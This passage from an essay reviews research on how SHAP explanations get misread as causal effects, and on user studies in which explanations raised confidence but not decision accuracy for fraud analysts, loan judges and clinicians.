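Many researchers use SHAP to learn about customers, patients or markets rather than about the model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 700 business papers that cite SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. Some took a positive score to mean that a feature has a positive effect on the outcome, and others took the ranking of scores as a ranking of how strongly features influence the outcome in reality. One paper concluded that SHAP shows which smartphone features customers prefer. Another recommended a machine-learning model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

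Ragodos and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data in which they knew the true effect of every feature. They used a linear relationship to make the task easy. Even so, SHAP and LIME scores typically failed to match the true effects, often in sign as well as size, and the match got worse with more features. This happened even when the model was accurate, the features were independent and no relevant feature was left out.

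The main reason is that anybody below the average gets a score with the opposite sign to the effect, which is also why the lender's score of −20 is misleading. Dividing the scores by the distance from the average improved the results, and so did averaging the explanations of several accurate models, but neither removed the problem. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use SHAP to suggest hypotheses and then test them by other means.

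An effect that is correct in their sense is still an association in the data. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a medical review, warns doctors that a feature with a high SHAP value does not necessarily cause the outcome, and that the score doesn't explain why a particular patient fell ill.

Users can make the same mistake with low scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trials' survival results. A value near zero can mean that a criterion has no effect, but it can also mean that the criterion helps in some combinations and hurts in others, as x₁ does in Létoffé and colleagues' tree.

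### Do explanations improve decisions?

People might make better decisions with SHAP scores than without them, even if the scores don't support precise inferences. Comparing the accuracy of people's decisions with and without the scores would test this directly.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports such a test. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from four public datasets and from real financial transactions. For each case, they made a yes-or-no decision about risk and rated their confidence. The same participants saw cases with different versions of SHAP and cases with no explanation, in random order and without knowing which version they had. The screen layout stayed the same throughout. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between analysts, datasets and models.

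None of the eight versions improved the analysts' performance compared with no explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Accuracy in this study includes error detection, because an analyst who notices and overrules a wrong model score makes a correct decision. The automatic measures of quality didn't help in choosing a version either, because explanations that scored well for faithfulness or for concentrating on few features weren't reliably the ones that analysts found clear or useful.

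The researchers, several of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a worrying sign of it, but direct proof would require showing that the explanations led analysts to accept more of the model's mistakes. The study could also have missed a small improvement in accuracy, because if the reviews were spread evenly, the eight versions and the control had only about 400 each.

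*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found similar results for loan decisions. In the study, 288 people each judged eight loan requests with no AI help, with only the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations didn't improve accuracy more than the other forms of AI help did. High stated confidence in the AI's prediction clearly increased people's reliance on it. Users found counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a different decision, harder to understand. But these explanations reduced mental effort and increased reliance, particularly when the AI was right.

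SHAP does much better in studies that ask people for their opinion of it. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with text from a language model increased their trust in a heartbeat classifier, and 9 said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiologists and their colleagues in cardiovascular care also strongly supported SHAP charts. They liked the quick overview. Several didn't know what a SHAP value was, but a short explanation cleared this up.

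Many of the doctors also said that the charts matched their clinical experience. One said that the blood marker at the top was the one they would have guessed. It is reasonable to want this from a medical model, but a chart can match a doctor's expectations even when the prediction is wrong. Neither result comes from comparing the doctors' diagnoses with and without SHAP.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations people need under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Their verdicts on SHAP charts for single decisions ranged from "somewhat useful" to "uninformative", and two thought the charts could mislead. Some nevertheless thought the charts could help customers contest a decision by showing where to inquire further. Most of the objections above don't rule out this modest use, since a customer who asks about the wrong feature can still get a correct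 answer.

Users' opinions of explanations are also weak evidence that they understand them. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a hospital gave nurses SHAP explanations of their shift schedules and an hour of training. Of 156 nurses, 82 looked at the explanations regularly, and those who used them more were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46). The researchers note that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. They didn't test whether the nurses read the rankings correctly.

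Explanations have helped people in some controlled settings. In Singh and colleagues' study, contextual decomposition helped students pick the more accurate of two text classifiers. Explanations of Ribeiro and colleagues' atheism classifier showed that it relied on odd words, a flaw that its high accuracy had hidden. In both cases, people were judging a whole model and could recognise a bad reason. A fraud analyst who sees that a payment's size raised its risk score can't judge the score this way, because size is a plausible reason whether the score is right or wrong.

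*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a more general account of when explanations help. It reanalyses two experiments in which people judged texts with the help of an AI, and measures an explanation's value as the gain in accuracy over people who worked without one. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to detect deceptive writing. The benefit differed a great deal between that task and judging a text's sentiment, depending on how much people could already work out for themselves. The paper suggests first running a pilot without explanations to find out what people are missing, then choosing explanations that supply it.
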